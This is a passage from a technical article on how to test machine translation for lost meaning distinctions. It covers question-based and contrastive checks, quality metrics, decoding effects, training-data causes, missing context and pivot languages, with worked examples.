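4. The same model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from a back-translation.
5. A program compares each pair of answers and averages the similarities.

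For example, "She has been taking warfarin for a year" might be mistranslated into Italian as "Ha preso il warfarin per un anno", which back-translates as "She took warfarin for a year". The answers to "Which drug?" and "For how long?" are the same for the original and the back-translation, but the answer to "Is she still taking it?" changes from yes to no. The average score is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or about 0.67, which doesn't look alarming, so a user should also read the answers that differ.

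The method typically misses an error when the model doesn't generate the third question, because the translation then gets a perfect score. AskQE generated about three questions per sentence. In the Covid-19 texts that Ki and colleagues used for development, nearly half of the questions were about a quantity or a definition, and only 16% were about whether something was true.

Ki and colleagues chose back-translation because their model answered questions better in English than across languages. They expected that a good back-translation system might add an error but would rarely hide one. The Turkish nurse is a counterexample, because AskQE would give the same answer from the source and the back-translation when asked whether the nurse is a man or a woman.

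AskQE separated minor from serious errors better when GPT-4o had inserted them into human translations than when the errors were real. With the inserted errors, the answers overlapped by 0.82 on average after a misspelling and by 0.50 after a change of meaning, although AskQE had trouble with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". With the real errors in the medical texts, the average fell only from 0.74 for the mildest class to 0.69 for critical errors, a gap too small to separate individual translations reliably.

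AskQE led to the right decision on 76% of the medical translations, compared with 69% for the back-translation score and 60% to 64% for two established quality estimation models. Ki and colleagues also tried a cruder rule, which rejected a translation only if the number of mismatched answers passed a threshold. With the threshold at five, this rule was right 74% of the time. Most sentences had fewer than five questions, so the rule can't have rejected many translations, and accepting nearly everything would apparently have worked almost as well as AskQE.

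Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, used questions to compare alternative English translations of whole paragraphs from novels. A language model answers each question from the original and from each translation, and their method, TREQA, selects the translation whose answers are closer to those from the original. Without a human reference, the best version of TREQA agreed with expert preferences on 57.8% of 180 passages, compared with 55.6% for the quality estimation model xCOMET and about 50% for guessing. The margin of error is about seven points, so the results don't establish whether TREQA or xCOMET is better. Experts may also prefer a translation for its style, which questions about content won't detect.

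One variant of TREQA shows the model the translations before it writes the questions, so that it can ask about their differences. This raised GPT-4o's agreement from 43.9% to 56.7% but lowered Qwen2.5's from 57.8% to 46.7%. The models also tended to copy their "correct" answers from whichever translation came first. Fernandes and colleagues reduced this problem by answering the questions again from the original text. The remaining failures included questions that missed the error or repeated it, and answers that the passage didn't support.

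### Scoring the translation against an altered source

None of the checks so far considers what else the source might have been. Contrastive conditioning, which Vamvas and Sennrich introduced in 2021, does this without a new translation. It takes the finished translation y and uses a translation model to calculate how probable y would be for the real source x and for an altered source x′ with a different meaning. The result can be written as

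score = p(y | x) / (p(y | x) + p(y | x′)).

A score near 1 means that y fits the real source much better than the altered one. A score near 0 means the reverse, which indicates false collapse. A score near 0.5 means that y fits both about equally well, as happens in ambiguous collapse.

In the earlier cut-finger example, the ambiguous "Je me suis coupé le doigt" had an invented probability of 0.5 for "I cut my finger off" and 0.6 for "I cut my finger". The score is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.45, so the check would flag a sentence that a bilingual reviewer could reasonably approve.

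If the source contains an ambiguous word, the tester adds a cue to each version. For example, a translation might use *il bibliotecario* for a librarian whom the text later calls "she". To check it, the tester would begin one source with "the female librarian" and the other with "the male librarian". The masculine noun should be far more probable for the second source, so the score would be close to 0.

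Vamvas and Sennrich later adapted the idea to find omissions. They delete part of the source and recompute the translation's probability. If the probability rises, the translator probably left that part out. A program can test each phrase in turn, so nobody has to guess in advance which detail is missing.

The scoring model must assign probabilities to text it didn't generate, which many commercial services don't allow. Its biases also affect the score. If it is strongly biased towards the masculine for librarians, it may give *il bibliotecario* a fairly high probability even for "the female librarian", which moves the score towards 0.5. Apart from deletions, the check can find only confusions that someone has listed in advance.

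### Detectors of small meaning differences

Small differences in meaning are common even between texts that people treat as exact translations. Briakou (2023), in *Detecting Fine-Grained Semantic Divergences to Improve Translation Understanding Across Languages*, trained a model to find them without human labels. Briakou started with sentence pairs that match and made small or large edits to create pairs that don't. The model, based on a multilingual version of BERT, learns to score the closer match higher. It can also learn to label the words that differ.

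Another program locates the problem by deleting matching phrases from both sentences and scoring what is left. It highlights the phrases whose removal improves the score most, with a bonus for short ones. Suppose "The clinic closes early on Fridays in summer" becomes "La clinique ferme tôt le vendredi". Deleting "on Fridays in summer" and "le vendredi" leaves two sentences that match, so the program would highlight those phrases. A bilingual reader would then quickly see that "in summer" is missing from the translation.

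Briakou tested whether highlights help people find critical errors in Portuguese machine translations of English texts. Bilingual speakers who saw the highlights found significantly more of the negation errors. Their precision (the share of their warnings that were right) did not improve significantly, and neither did any result on a separate set of errors from WMT. Sentences with the same meaning but different grammar caused false highlights. A detector can't distinguish differences that matter from those that don't, so someone still has to read what it marks.

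### General quality scores

Quality estimation takes the least work, since the team only has to send translations with low scores to a reviewer. But the scores are often a poor indicator of whether a single distinction has been lost.

ACES, a challenge set that Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou published in 2022, tests how well metrics detect translation errors. Each item has a source, a good translation and one with a known error, and a metric passes if it scores the good translation higher. The set covers 68 types of error and 146 language pairs. One main finding was that many metrics made too little use of the source.

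The 2025 WMT results support the same conclusion. Lavie and colleagues measured how often each scoring system agreed with human annotators on which of two translation systems was better, and on which of two translations of the same source was better. The table gives averages over 14 language pairs, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Scoring system | What it reads besides the translation | Agreement on systems | Agreement on single translations |
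|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | Source | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Human reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Source | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| Sentinel-cand | Nothing | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi 2022 | Source | 0.526 | 0.484 |

GPT-4.1 was the best of these at ranking systems, where mistakes on individual sentences average out, but YiSi-1 was better at judging single translations. The single-translation results, in the last column, are the relevant ones for a hospital with one letter to check, but YiSi-1 needs a human reference translation, which the hospital doesn't have.

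Sentinel-cand is a metric deliberately designed to score translations without the source, so it can't check whether the meaning survived. It still did slightly better than CometKiwi 2022, a widely used quality estimation model. A metric can evidently agree with annotators fairly well just by detecting features that bad translations tend to have, but a fluent collapse doesn't show those features. Lavie and colleagues caution that the 2025 texts were unusually long and difficult and covered more languages than before, which may explain some of the surprising rankings.

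Two of that year's challenge sets revealed more specific weaknesses. One contains translations that start faithfully and then continue with fluent but irrelevant text, and several popular metrics often scored them highly. The other tests for gender bias. If an English text doesn't specify a cleaner's sex, the Spanish translations "el limpiador" and "la limpiadora" deserve the same score. Every metric in the analysis scored masculine and feminine versions differently, and most scored the masculine higher overall, though often not for jobs such as nursing and cleaning. When the source does specify the person's sex, a metric with this bias could give the wrong translation a higher score.

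In 2026, WMT added a task that is closer to the hospital's problem, which is to pick out the translations with no errors. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe an entry that asks GPT-5.4 for a score and turns it into a yes or no. The task uses the Matthews correlation coefficient. If TP and TN are the good translations accepted and the bad ones rejected, and FP and FN are the bad ones accepted and the good ones rejected, then

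MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

On this measure, a perfect check scores 1 and a check that accepts everything scores 0, however many of the translations are good. It would therefore reveal the problem that accuracy hid in the AskQE experiment.

Garland and Berger also had to choose a threshold without knowing how the 2026 annotators would score. They looked for a prompt whose results stayed steady over a range of thresholds, even if another prompt had a higher but narrower peak. Teams with few labelled examples could sensibly do the same. They should set a separate threshold for each language, because *XQ-MEval* (2026) found that metrics' scores are biased between languages. A metric used to train the translator shouldn't also be used to check its translations.

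Smaller models are catching up with larger ones at judging translations. The organisers' report on the 2026 evaluation task, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters ranked translation systems better than traditional neural metrics did. A hospital could run such a model without sending patients' letters to an outside company. But that result, too, is about ranking systems, so the hospital would still have to test the model on individual letters.

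### Matching the check to the loss

In the table, "data" means that a study tested the check on that kind of loss, but not necessarily that it compared every method. Entries marked "reasoning" are inferred from how the methods work, so a team should try those checks on a few known errors before relying on them.

| What the translation may have lost | Check most likely to catch it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
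| A "not" | Entailment on a back-translation, if the models handle the language well | Data: Wang and Hu's Swahili pairs |
| A quantity or limit, such as "at least" | Back-translation, comparing the amounts | Data: *SemMT* |
| A fact that the translator changed | Questions answered from the source and a back-translation | Data: the planted errors of Ki and colleagues |
| The meaning of an idiom, through literal rendering | A large scoring model that passes a test on idioms, such as Gemma-4-31B | Data: Marmonier and colleagues |
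| The right sense of an ambiguous word | Contrastive conditioning, with each sense spelled out in the source | Reasoning |
| Gender, where the target language marks it | Contrastive conditioning, with "male" and "female" added to the source | Reasoning |
| A detail that the target sentence leaves open | Contrastive conditioning, with the detail deleted from the source | Reasoning |
| Whether something is still going on | A yes-or-no question on exactly that point | Reasoning |
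| Degree, such as "severe" | Entailment from the translation to the source | Reasoning |
| The tone or image of a figurative phrase | A bilingual reader who marks style separately from meaning | Reasoning |

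## Finding the cause in training data and decoding

A collision can happen because the model gives both source sentences the same probabilities throughout, or because it gives them different probabilities but decoding still produces the same translation. Testers should find out which happened, because a better decoding method can recover the difference between the sources only if the probabilities reflect it.

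### How decoding drops a difference

Cohn-Gordon and Goodman's two sentences about glasses both became "Er trägt eine Brille", although German has a clearer sentence for each. "Er trägt gerade eine Brille" means he has glasses on now, and "Er ist Brillenträger" means he is someone who wears glasses. Suppose a model gives the three German sentences the invented probabilities in the table, and no other translations are possible.

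| German sentence | Source A: "He is wearing glasses" | Source B: "He wears glasses" |
|---|---|---|
| Er trägt eine Brille (neutral) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Er trägt gerade eine Brille (specific to A) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Er ist Brillenträger (specific to B) | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Greedy decoding starts with "Er". For source A, "trägt" comes next with a probability of 0.95, because two of the three sentences continue that way. Then "eine" is more likely than "gerade" (0.58 to 0.42), so the output is the neutral sentence. For source B, "trägt" is more likely than "ist" (0.60 to 0.40), and "eine" is then much more likely than "gerade", so the output is again the neutral sentence. Beam search also outputs the neutral sentence for both sources, since its probability of 0.55 is the highest in both columns. Both methods therefore give the two sources the same translation every time.

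With sampling, the outputs are identical only when both draws happen to produce the same sentence:

0.55² + (0.40 × 0.05) + (0.05 × 0.40) = 0.3425, or about 34% of the time.

Most of that large apparent improvement doesn't help the reader. Each translation is still neutral 55% of the time, and both sources get their own specific sentence in only 16% of runs (0.40²). In nearly 10% of runs, at least one source gets the other's specific sentence, an outright error that greedy decoding and beam search would not have made here.

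Many systems fall between these extremes because they sample at a low temperature. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values concentrate them on the most probable words until sampling becomes the same as greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.5, the two glasses sentences would receive identical translations about 45% of the time. A collision rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the temperature.

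Decoding can drop the specific meaning even when the model assigns it more total probability than the neutral one. Suppose that, for source A, translations that make clear the action is happening now have a total probability of 0.60, split equally among four wordings (with *gerade*, *im Moment*, *momentan* and *zurzeit*), so each has 0.15. The neutral translation has a single wording with a probability of 0.40, so a decoder that selects the most probable sentence outputs that one.

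### Checking whether the model kept the difference

To find where the difference was lost, the tester can compare the probabilities of the two specific sentences, even though the system output neither. For source A, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, so the model assigns the right sentence eight times the probability of the wrong one. For source B, the ratio of the same two sentences, in the same order, is 0.05 / 0.40, or one eighth. The model therefore distinguishes the two sources, and the difference is lost in decoding.

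The ratio for one source isn't enough. If the model gave the sentence with *gerade* eight times the probability of the other for both sources, it would simply have a preference for that sentence. With *a* and *b* as the two specific translations, the full comparison is

R = [p(a | A) / p(b | A)] / [p(a | B) / p(b | B)].

In the example, R is 8 divided by one eighth, which is 64. If R is 1, changing the source did not affect the choice between *a* and *b*. Each German sentence appears once with each source, so a preference for short or common sentences largely cancels out.

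Contrastive conditioning would score the neutral sentence 0.5 here, which correctly indicates a collapse but doesn't show whether the model could have done better.

| What the tester finds | Likely place of the loss |
|---|---|
| R is far above 1, and the neutral sentence is the most probable | Decoding |
| R is far above 1, but both specific sentences are extremely improbable | Training data that rarely contain such wording, made worse by decoding |
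| R is near 1, and the same specific sentence leads for both sources | The model, which follows a fixed preference |
| R is near 1, and neither specific sentence leads | The model's internal representation of the sources, or an input without the necessary clue |

There is no standard threshold for "far above 1". A tester can gauge normal variation by replacing source B with a paraphrase of source A, such as "He's wearing glasses", which should give an R close to 1.

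If a service doesn't reveal probabilities, the tester can translate each source 100 times at a temperature of 1 and count how many translations use each wording. In the example, source A should produce about 40 sentences with *gerade* and 5 with *Brillenträger*, and source B the reverse. For real sentences, the tester should count every wording that expresses the distinction, because exact repeats can be rare.

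### What beam search does to real translations

*Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) describes beam search as one of the most widely used decoding methods in translation, usually with three to five candidates at a time, and cites evidence that it also suits translation with large language models. Developers of conversational systems have largely abandoned it, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Findings about beam search therefore apply most directly to dedicated translation systems.

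The best evidence that decoding narrows the output comes from *To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (Luo, Cherry and Foster, 2024). They trained models to translate English into French, German and Chinese, held back a million sentence pairs for each language, and compared the grammatical structure of the machine translations with that of the human ones. In French, human translators kept the English structure for 37.9% of the content words that had a single counterpart, while the model kept it for 44.7%. The gap was similar in German and much smaller in Chinese.

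When Luo and colleagues instead sampled translations from the same models, the structures were even more varied than in the human translations. The models had evidently learned the variety, and beam search had removed it. Its effect was strongest where the structure that copies the English made up about 40% to 50% of the sampled translations. We would expect this from the glasses example, since always picking the most likely option changes the proportions most when that option has only a narrow lead.

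Luo and colleagues also found that beam search favoured the English-like structure where human translators seldom used it. This is harder to explain, because a decoder that simply exaggerates majorities should have made the structure rarer still. They suspect something in the design of the models. The cause could also be how probability is split between translations, since a literal translation with a 30% share of the probability can still be the most probable single sentence if the other 70% is spread over many freer ones.

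The study measured only grammar, and a sentence that copies English structure may still preserve every distinction in meaning. But one finding is more closely related to collapse. For every 100 content words in the English, human translators added about 27 French words with no counterpart in the source, and the machine added 13. Translators often have to add a word, such as the German *gerade*, to keep a distinction that the target grammar doesn't mark. Luo and colleagues didn't examine what the added words meant, so we don't know how many of them preserved such a distinction.

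Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, tested how typical beam search's output is of the model's translations. They trained translation models between English and three other languages, then drew 1,000 random translations of each test sentence from the model. For English and German, beam search's translation appeared among the 1,000 for fewer than half of the test sentences. For Nepali and Sinhala, which had little training data, it appeared for 5% to 8%. Beam search also tended to produce shorter translations than human translators did, which makes it less likely to preserve a distinction that needs an extra word.

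Eikema and Aziz cite Stahlberg and Byrne, who found that the most probable translation of a sentence is often empty. A decoder that always found the most probable output would give all of those sentences the same empty translation, an extreme form of collapse. Beam search usually avoids this because it examines only a few candidates.

Random sampling does not solve the problem, however. On the English and German test sentences, single samples averaged 23.6 on METEOR, a measure of similarity to a human translation, while beam search averaged 37.1. Eikema and Aziz suggest drawing many samples and returning the one that most resembles the rest. This makes better use of the model's probabilities, but in the glasses example it would probably return the neutral sentence again. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) accepts their finding that the most probable output can be bad, but looks for the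 causes of bad outputs instead of rejecting the search for probable ones altogether.

A moderate temperature may be a reasonable compromise. *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation* (2026) drew ten translations per source from language models at a temperature of 0.5. The wording was clearly more varied than with greedy decoding, and the quality was similar. However, wording can vary without following differences in the source, and neither this study nor Eikema and Aziz's used contrast pairs to check.

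### Frequent words become more frequent

The preferences that decoding exaggerates mostly come from the training text. If human translators wrote "Er trägt eine Brille" in 55 out of 100 cases, a model that learned this perfectly would give it a probability of 0.55, but beam search would still choose it every time.

In *Lost in Translation* (2019), Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way showed this kind of amplification in translations from English into French and Spanish. In their training text, taken from European Parliament debates, "picture" appears in Spanish as *imagen*, *imágenes*, *visión*, *foto* and several other words. The trained systems used *imagen*, the most common translation, even more often than it appeared in the training text, and never used the rarest ones.

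They also had the systems translate the English sentences from the systems' own training data, so unfamiliar text can't explain the losses. About two-thirds of the 131,000 different French words in the training data never appeared in the output of their Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current translators. Nearly all the missing words were infrequent.

That figure exaggerates the problem in modern systems. The 2019 models worked with whole words, whereas current ones can build rare words from smaller pieces. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, repeated the test with word pieces. In the Transformer's French, the ratio of different words to total words, a common measure of variety, fell by about 31%, compared with 63% in the earlier experiment. The loss was still clear, and it appeared in all nine of their measures.

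Most of this evidence concerns only how varied the vocabulary is, not whether the translation preserves meaning. A translator that always writes *foto* for a photograph and *imagen* for a general impression has a limited vocabulary but keeps the two senses of "picture" apart. If it alternated between the words at random, its vocabulary would be more varied, but the distinction would be lost.

Vanmassenhove and colleagues give a good reason to expect that meaning suffers too. A model that only maximises probability tends to choose the more frequent word, whether the options are synonyms or French *intelligent* and *intelligente*. Losing a synonym matters little to a reader, but the same tendency can remove the feminine form, which shows the speaker's sex.

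The study's closest measure of such a loss is a count of the French word for "president". Between the human text and the Transformer's translation of the same debates, the masculine *président* fell from 93,774 occurrences to 92,946, while the feminine *présidente* fell from 1,490 to 617. Some of the missing feminine forms could be mistranslations that turned a woman into a man, but the count doesn't show what replaced them, or whether a *Madame* next to the title still made the person's sex clear.

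Current language models lose much less variety. Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation*, had four models translate 1,000 English sentences each from news, literature and poetry into Dutch. The table shows the number of different words per 100 words of text.

| Text | Human | mBART | Jamba 1.5 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
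| News | 23.2 | 21.1 | 22.7 | 22.5 | 22.3 |
| Literature | 20.6 | 19.7 | 20.9 | 20.7 | 20.8 |
| Poetry | 33.8 | 27.0 | 28.8 | 30.2 | 30.3 |

The three language models were slightly higher than the human text in literature and slightly lower in news. Only mBART, an older dedicated translation model, was lower throughout. The large gap in poetry may not be caused by the models. The human text was the original Dutch poems, while the models worked from English translations of them, so the comparison is partly between poets and translators.

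These results weaken the claim that machine translation always impoverishes vocabulary, but they don't show that the newer models collapse fewer meanings. Testers may find it more relevant that when Shterionov and colleagues trained a program to identify who had produced each translation, it generally recognised the human text more easily than it could tell Jamba, GPT-4o and DeepSeek apart. If the models also favour the same neutral wordings, asking a second model for a translation won't expose a collapse. The study didn't test whether they do, and another of its methods, which grouped the texts by the words they used, hardly separated human and machine translations.

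### Literal habits in the training translations

In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated why language models often produce translationese, wording that follows the source too closely, even though they learn mostly from ordinary text. The study used 200 English documents for translation into Chinese and 100 German documents for translation into English. Three professional translators marked every unnaturally literal passage in the output of five models. A document counted as affected if such passages made up more than a fifth of it.

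When models were simply asked to translate into Chinese, the share of affected documents ranged from 36% for ALMA-13B, the best model, to 76% for Mistral-7B, the worst. Asking for a natural style in the prompt didn't reliably help, and in one comparison GPT-4's share rose from 50% to 53%. Having GPT-4 polish its own translation worked much better, cutting its share from 43% to 25%. GPT-4 could therefore write more naturally than it did when asked only to translate.

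Li and colleagues suspected that the problem came from the training examples. The translators examined 500 pairs from ALMA's training set and found that literal passages made up more than a fifth of the translation in 40.4% of the English–Chinese pairs and 34.2% of the German–English ones. These were human translations from standard test collections, which developers tend to regard as high quality.

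To test the explanation, Li and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on three versions of about 31,600 translation pairs. The first version had the original translations, the second had new ones by GPT-4, and the third had the originals polished by GPT-4. The translators then ranked the output of the Llama models from 1 (most natural) to 3.

| Training translations | English–Chinese rank | German–English rank |
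|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New translations by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Originals polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The middle row makes the experiment convincing because it suggests that the models didn't improve only because GPT-4 writes well. If they had, training on GPT-4's own translations should have helped about as much as training on examples it had polished. Training on polished examples also made the output more natural than polishing the finished translations did.

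Translation quality, as measured by CometKiwi, rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points out of 100 for both models, and new translations by GPT-4 produced similar gains. CometKiwi tends to favour literal translations of idioms, so a higher score for less literal output is somewhat more persuasive than usual. Polished training data also helped in translation from English into German, Russian, Czech and Icelandic, though only automatic scores support that result.

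An easier remedy is to leave out the worst examples. Li and colleagues ranked the training translations by perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and treated unpredictable text as unnatural. Removing the worst 20% improved both naturalness and quality. Naturalness kept improving with up to 40% removed, but removing too many translations damaged both.

One of their examples does involve a change of meaning. The German phrase *mit etwas aufwarten* means "offer something", but in a main clause the verb splits and *auf* moves to the end. The model trained on the original translations missed the *auf* and wrote that the amplifiers "wait with an authenticity". A German sentence about something that actually waits would get the same English verb. After training on polished data, the model wrote that the amplifiers "deliver a level of authenticity".

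Otherwise, the study measures literalness, not collapse, and its remedy could reduce literalness while increasing collapse. In another example, polishing changes the literal translation "gain more quality of life" to "improve the quality of life". This is better English, but a German sentence with the ordinary verb for "improve" would be translated the same way. The loss is harmless here, but polishing could elsewhere replace an unusual, precise phrase with a common, vague one. Removing text with high perplexity could remove precise phrases from the training data. Anyone who uses these remedies should run the same contrast pairs before and after.

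### When machine translations become training data

Machine translation systems also learn from the output of earlier systems. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) matched translations among 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, using web pages from 2017 to 2020. Sentences that existed in eight or more languages scored about six points lower on an automatic quality scale than those in only two, a strong sign that machines had translated them. Thompson and colleagues concluded that in languages with little web text, machine translations make up a large part of the text online.

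In the glasses example, suppose that half of a new model's training translations come from people, who write the neutral sentence 55% of the time, and half from an older system that always writes it. If the new model learned these proportions exactly, it would give the neutral sentence a probability of 0.775, the right specific sentence 0.20 and the wrong one 0.025. Under sampling, identical outputs would rise from 34% to 61%. The ratio between the specific sentences would still be 8, so the model would still distinguish the two meanings. If the older system had supplied all the translations, both specific sentences would have a probability of zero, and no decoding method could recover them.

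In *Propagating machine translation traits to predict potential impact on the target language*, Aranberri and Pascual (2025) simulated that worst case. They trained an English–Spanish translation system on web text, then trained ten successors, each on Spanish produced by the previous one. On a test of a million sentences, the first system used 17% fewer distinct words than the original Spanish. Its successor lost less than 1% more, and later changes were even smaller. Most of the lost words had occurred fewer than ten times.

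The pattern makes sense if decoding causes most of the loss, because the first system's output contains few alternatives for the next one to drop. It also suggests that a steady decline over many generations is less worrying than the initial loss. But Aranberri and Pascual counted words rather than meanings, and rare words on the web include names and misspellings as well as precise terms.

Thompson and colleagues suggest filtering out sentences that exist in many languages and text that a detector flags as machine-translated. *Automatic Machine Translation Detection Using a Surrogate Multilingual Translation Model* (2025) describes one such detector, which estimates the probability that a person produced a translation. Filtering can help with collapse only if the remaining human translations express the distinction, and few human translations may remain in a language with little text of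 its own.

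## Finding the cause in missing context, pivot languages and internal representations

The difference between two sources can also disappear before decoding begins, in three ways that each need a separate test. The sentence that explained the difference may lie outside the text the system received. The system may translate through a pivot language that doesn't mark the difference. Or the model may receive both sources in full but represent them internally in nearly the same way.

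### Choices that depend on earlier sentences

A system that translates one sentence at a time has to treat "We all did" the same way in every text. After "You saw what happened", the sentence means "We all saw it", and after "You wanted to leave", it means "We all wanted to". Russian can't drop the verb this way, so the system has to guess which verb to use.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, give an example from film subtitles. A speaker tells Veronica "you saw what happened" and adds "We all did". Their system translated the second sentence into Russian as "My vse khoteli" ("We all wanted to").

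To measure how common errors that show up only in context are, annotators judged a sentence-by-sentence translator's output for 2,000 pairs of consecutive sentences. The translator had been trained on six million pairs of English and Russian subtitles. In 211 of the 2,000 pairs, annotators rejected at least one sentence on its own. In another 140, they accepted both sentences separately but rejected the combination. A reviewer who looks at single sentences would therefore miss about 40% of the faulty pairs. The true share may be higher, because annotators rejected a combination only if no further context could have made it right.

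Words such as "I" and "you" caused 37% of the 140 errors, and omitted words, as in "We all did", caused 29%. Inconsistent translations of a repeated word, such as two Russian versions of the name Julia, made up 14%. Most of the rest came from ambiguity (9%) and pronouns that refer to something mentioned earlier (6%).

Many of these errors are not collapse. In about a quarter of them, the Russian translation switched between formal and informal "you" for no reason. English doesn't make this distinction, so the translation added a difference instead of losing one. The clearest candidates for collapse are the wrong verbs, the ambiguity and the pronouns, which together make up roughly 29 of the 140 pairs, or 1.5% of all pairs in the study.

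*When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) searched for context-dependent choices without listing them in advance. The researchers trained small translators from English into 14 languages on transcripts of TED talks, in such a way that each could work with or without the preceding sentences. They then measured how much the context helped with each word of the human translation:

benefit = log [p(word | source, context) / p(word | source)].

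Both probabilities also depend on the words already written. In one talk, the speaker mentions people who know what society will be like in a generation, and adds "I don't". Turkish has to repeat the verb, as in "Ben bilmiyorum" ("I don't know"). If the context raised the probability of *bilmiyorum* from 0.05 to 0.60 (invented numbers), the benefit would be log 12, or about 2.5. A word that is just as predictable without the context scores 0.

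The words with the highest scores fell into five groups: repeated names and terms, formality, pronouns, omitted words and verb forms. Verb forms are easy to overlook. In Spanish, "he slept" is *durmió* if the sleep is a completed event and *dormía* if it is the background to something else, and often only the surrounding text shows which is meant.

### Translating with and without the context

In the same study, the researchers sent DeepL whole talks, then the same sentences one at a time. DeepL did better with whole talks on most of the five groups. Google's interface translated each sentence separately even when it received a whole document, and early trials suggested that Amazon's and Microsoft's did too. The systems date from April 2021, so the results are weak evidence about these services today, but the comparison is a good model for a practical test and is easy to repeat.

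For semantic collapse, the tester needs one sentence and two contexts that give it different meanings:

1. Translate "We all did" alone.
2. Translate it after "You saw the accident", with both sentences in one request.
3. Translate it after "You wanted to go home", again in one request.
4. Translate it after an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather.

If the verb is correct after both relevant contexts, the system can make the distinction, and any collapse in normal use comes from sending it too little text. If the verb is the same both times, the tester should put the clue inside the sentence, as in "We all saw the accident too". A correct translation then shows that the system can express the meaning but doesn't get it from the previous sentence, either because the service splits the text before translating it or because the model doesn't use the context it receives. The irrelevant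 sentence is a control, since some outputs change whenever anything in the input changes.

Large language models can take in whole documents, so their errors are often more likely to come from failing to use context than from lacking it. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mohammed and Niculae (2025) scrambled the context they gave to nine language models and two dedicated translation systems. Models translated documents better with context, but they did not translate pronouns better. A higher score for whole documents is therefore poor evidence that a model has used an earlier sentence to determine a particular meaning.

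Models may do better than their usual output suggests. *Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) tested repetition, pronouns, formality and verb forms, and found that language models handled them better when a quality score helped choose the output. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a benefit from step-by-step reasoning before the model answers. A tester who finds that context makes no difference should try both methods before concluding that the model can't use it.

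### What disappears on the way through English

Pivoting means translating between two languages through a third, usually English. Developers do this because many language pairs have few direct translations to train on, while most languages have at least some translations into English. The table shows a French request for help, addressed to one person, being translated into German this way.

| Step | To a friend | To a stranger |
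|---|---|---|
| French source | Tu peux m'aider ? | Vous pouvez m'aider ? |
| English pivot | Can you help me? | Can you help me? |
| German through the pivot | Kannst du mir helfen? | Kannst du mir helfen? |
| German translated directly | Kannst du mir helfen? | Können Sie mir helfen? |

French and German both mark the difference, but the English in the middle doesn't. If E is the translation into English and G the translation from English into German, the whole system is

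T(x) = G(E(x)).

Whenever E(x) = E(x′), it follows that T(x) = T(x′), however good G is. The German translator can only pick a form and be wrong for one of the two listeners. (If it chooses at random, the outputs may differ, but the difference has nothing to do with the French.)

When English is the pivot language, a better translation into English often wouldn't help, because the English may already be good. *DiaBLa* (Bawden, Rosset and colleagues, 2019) contains chats between French and English speakers, with reference translations written by people. One French speaker mentions "mon patient suivant" (a male patient), then corrects this to "ma patiente suivante" (a female patient). The human translation reads "it's time for my next patient. Or patient should I say." A Spanish translator working from the French could write *mi próximo paciente* and correct it to *mi próxima paciente*, but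 one working from the English couldn't tell what the speaker was correcting. *FairTranslate* (2025) gives a similar example, in which *infirmier* (a male nurse) and *infirmière* (a female nurse) both become "nurse".

However, English sometimes keeps a clue. "Vous pouvez m'aider, monsieur ?" becomes "Can you help me, sir?", and "sir" is enough for a German translator to choose *Sie*. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) found that a feature missing after one translation can reappear after the next, especially when the first and last languages use it in similar ways. This finding comes from a qualitative look at examples, so we can't infer from it how often a lost distinction comes back. A feature can also reappear by chance, for instance if the German translator always writes *Sie*.

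A pivot can also add information. Translating Turkish or Finnish into English can force a choice between "he" and "she" that the source didn't make, as *Translate With Care* (2025) points out. A direct Spanish translation of "O bir dişçi" could be "Es dentista", which leaves the dentist's sex open, as the Turkish does. If the English pivot is "He is a dentist", the Spanish may come out as "Él es dentista", which identifies the dentist as a man.

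A service may pivot for some language pairs but not others, and an update can change which ones. Pivoting isn't technically necessary, since Meta's open M2M-100 model can translate directly between 100 languages. Customers can also create a pivot themselves. A company that translates a Japanese manual into English and sends the English version to its other offices for translation has the same problem, even if every translator is excellent.

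### Comparing the direct and two-step routes

The test needs contrast pairs that the source and target languages distinguish but English doesn't. The tester asks the system for a French-to-German translation, then uses the same system, with the same context and settings, to translate the French into English and that English into German.

If the direct route keeps *du* and *Sie* distinct and the two-step route doesn't, the pivot causes the loss, and translating directly avoids it. If both routes lose the distinction, the service may be using a hidden pivot, or it may default to one form of address. Identical German from both routes makes a hidden pivot more likely but doesn't prove it, because short sentences often have one obvious translation.

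English words with several unrelated meanings give a better clue. French *ressort* (a metal coil) and *printemps* (the season) are both "spring" in English, while German has *Feder* and *Frühling*. If a French parts list containing *ressort* comes out in German with *Frühling*, English is by far the most likely explanation, because French and German each have separate words for the two meanings. Even this doesn't prove that the service produced an English sentence as an intermediate step, since a model trained mostly on English might mix up the two meanings internally.

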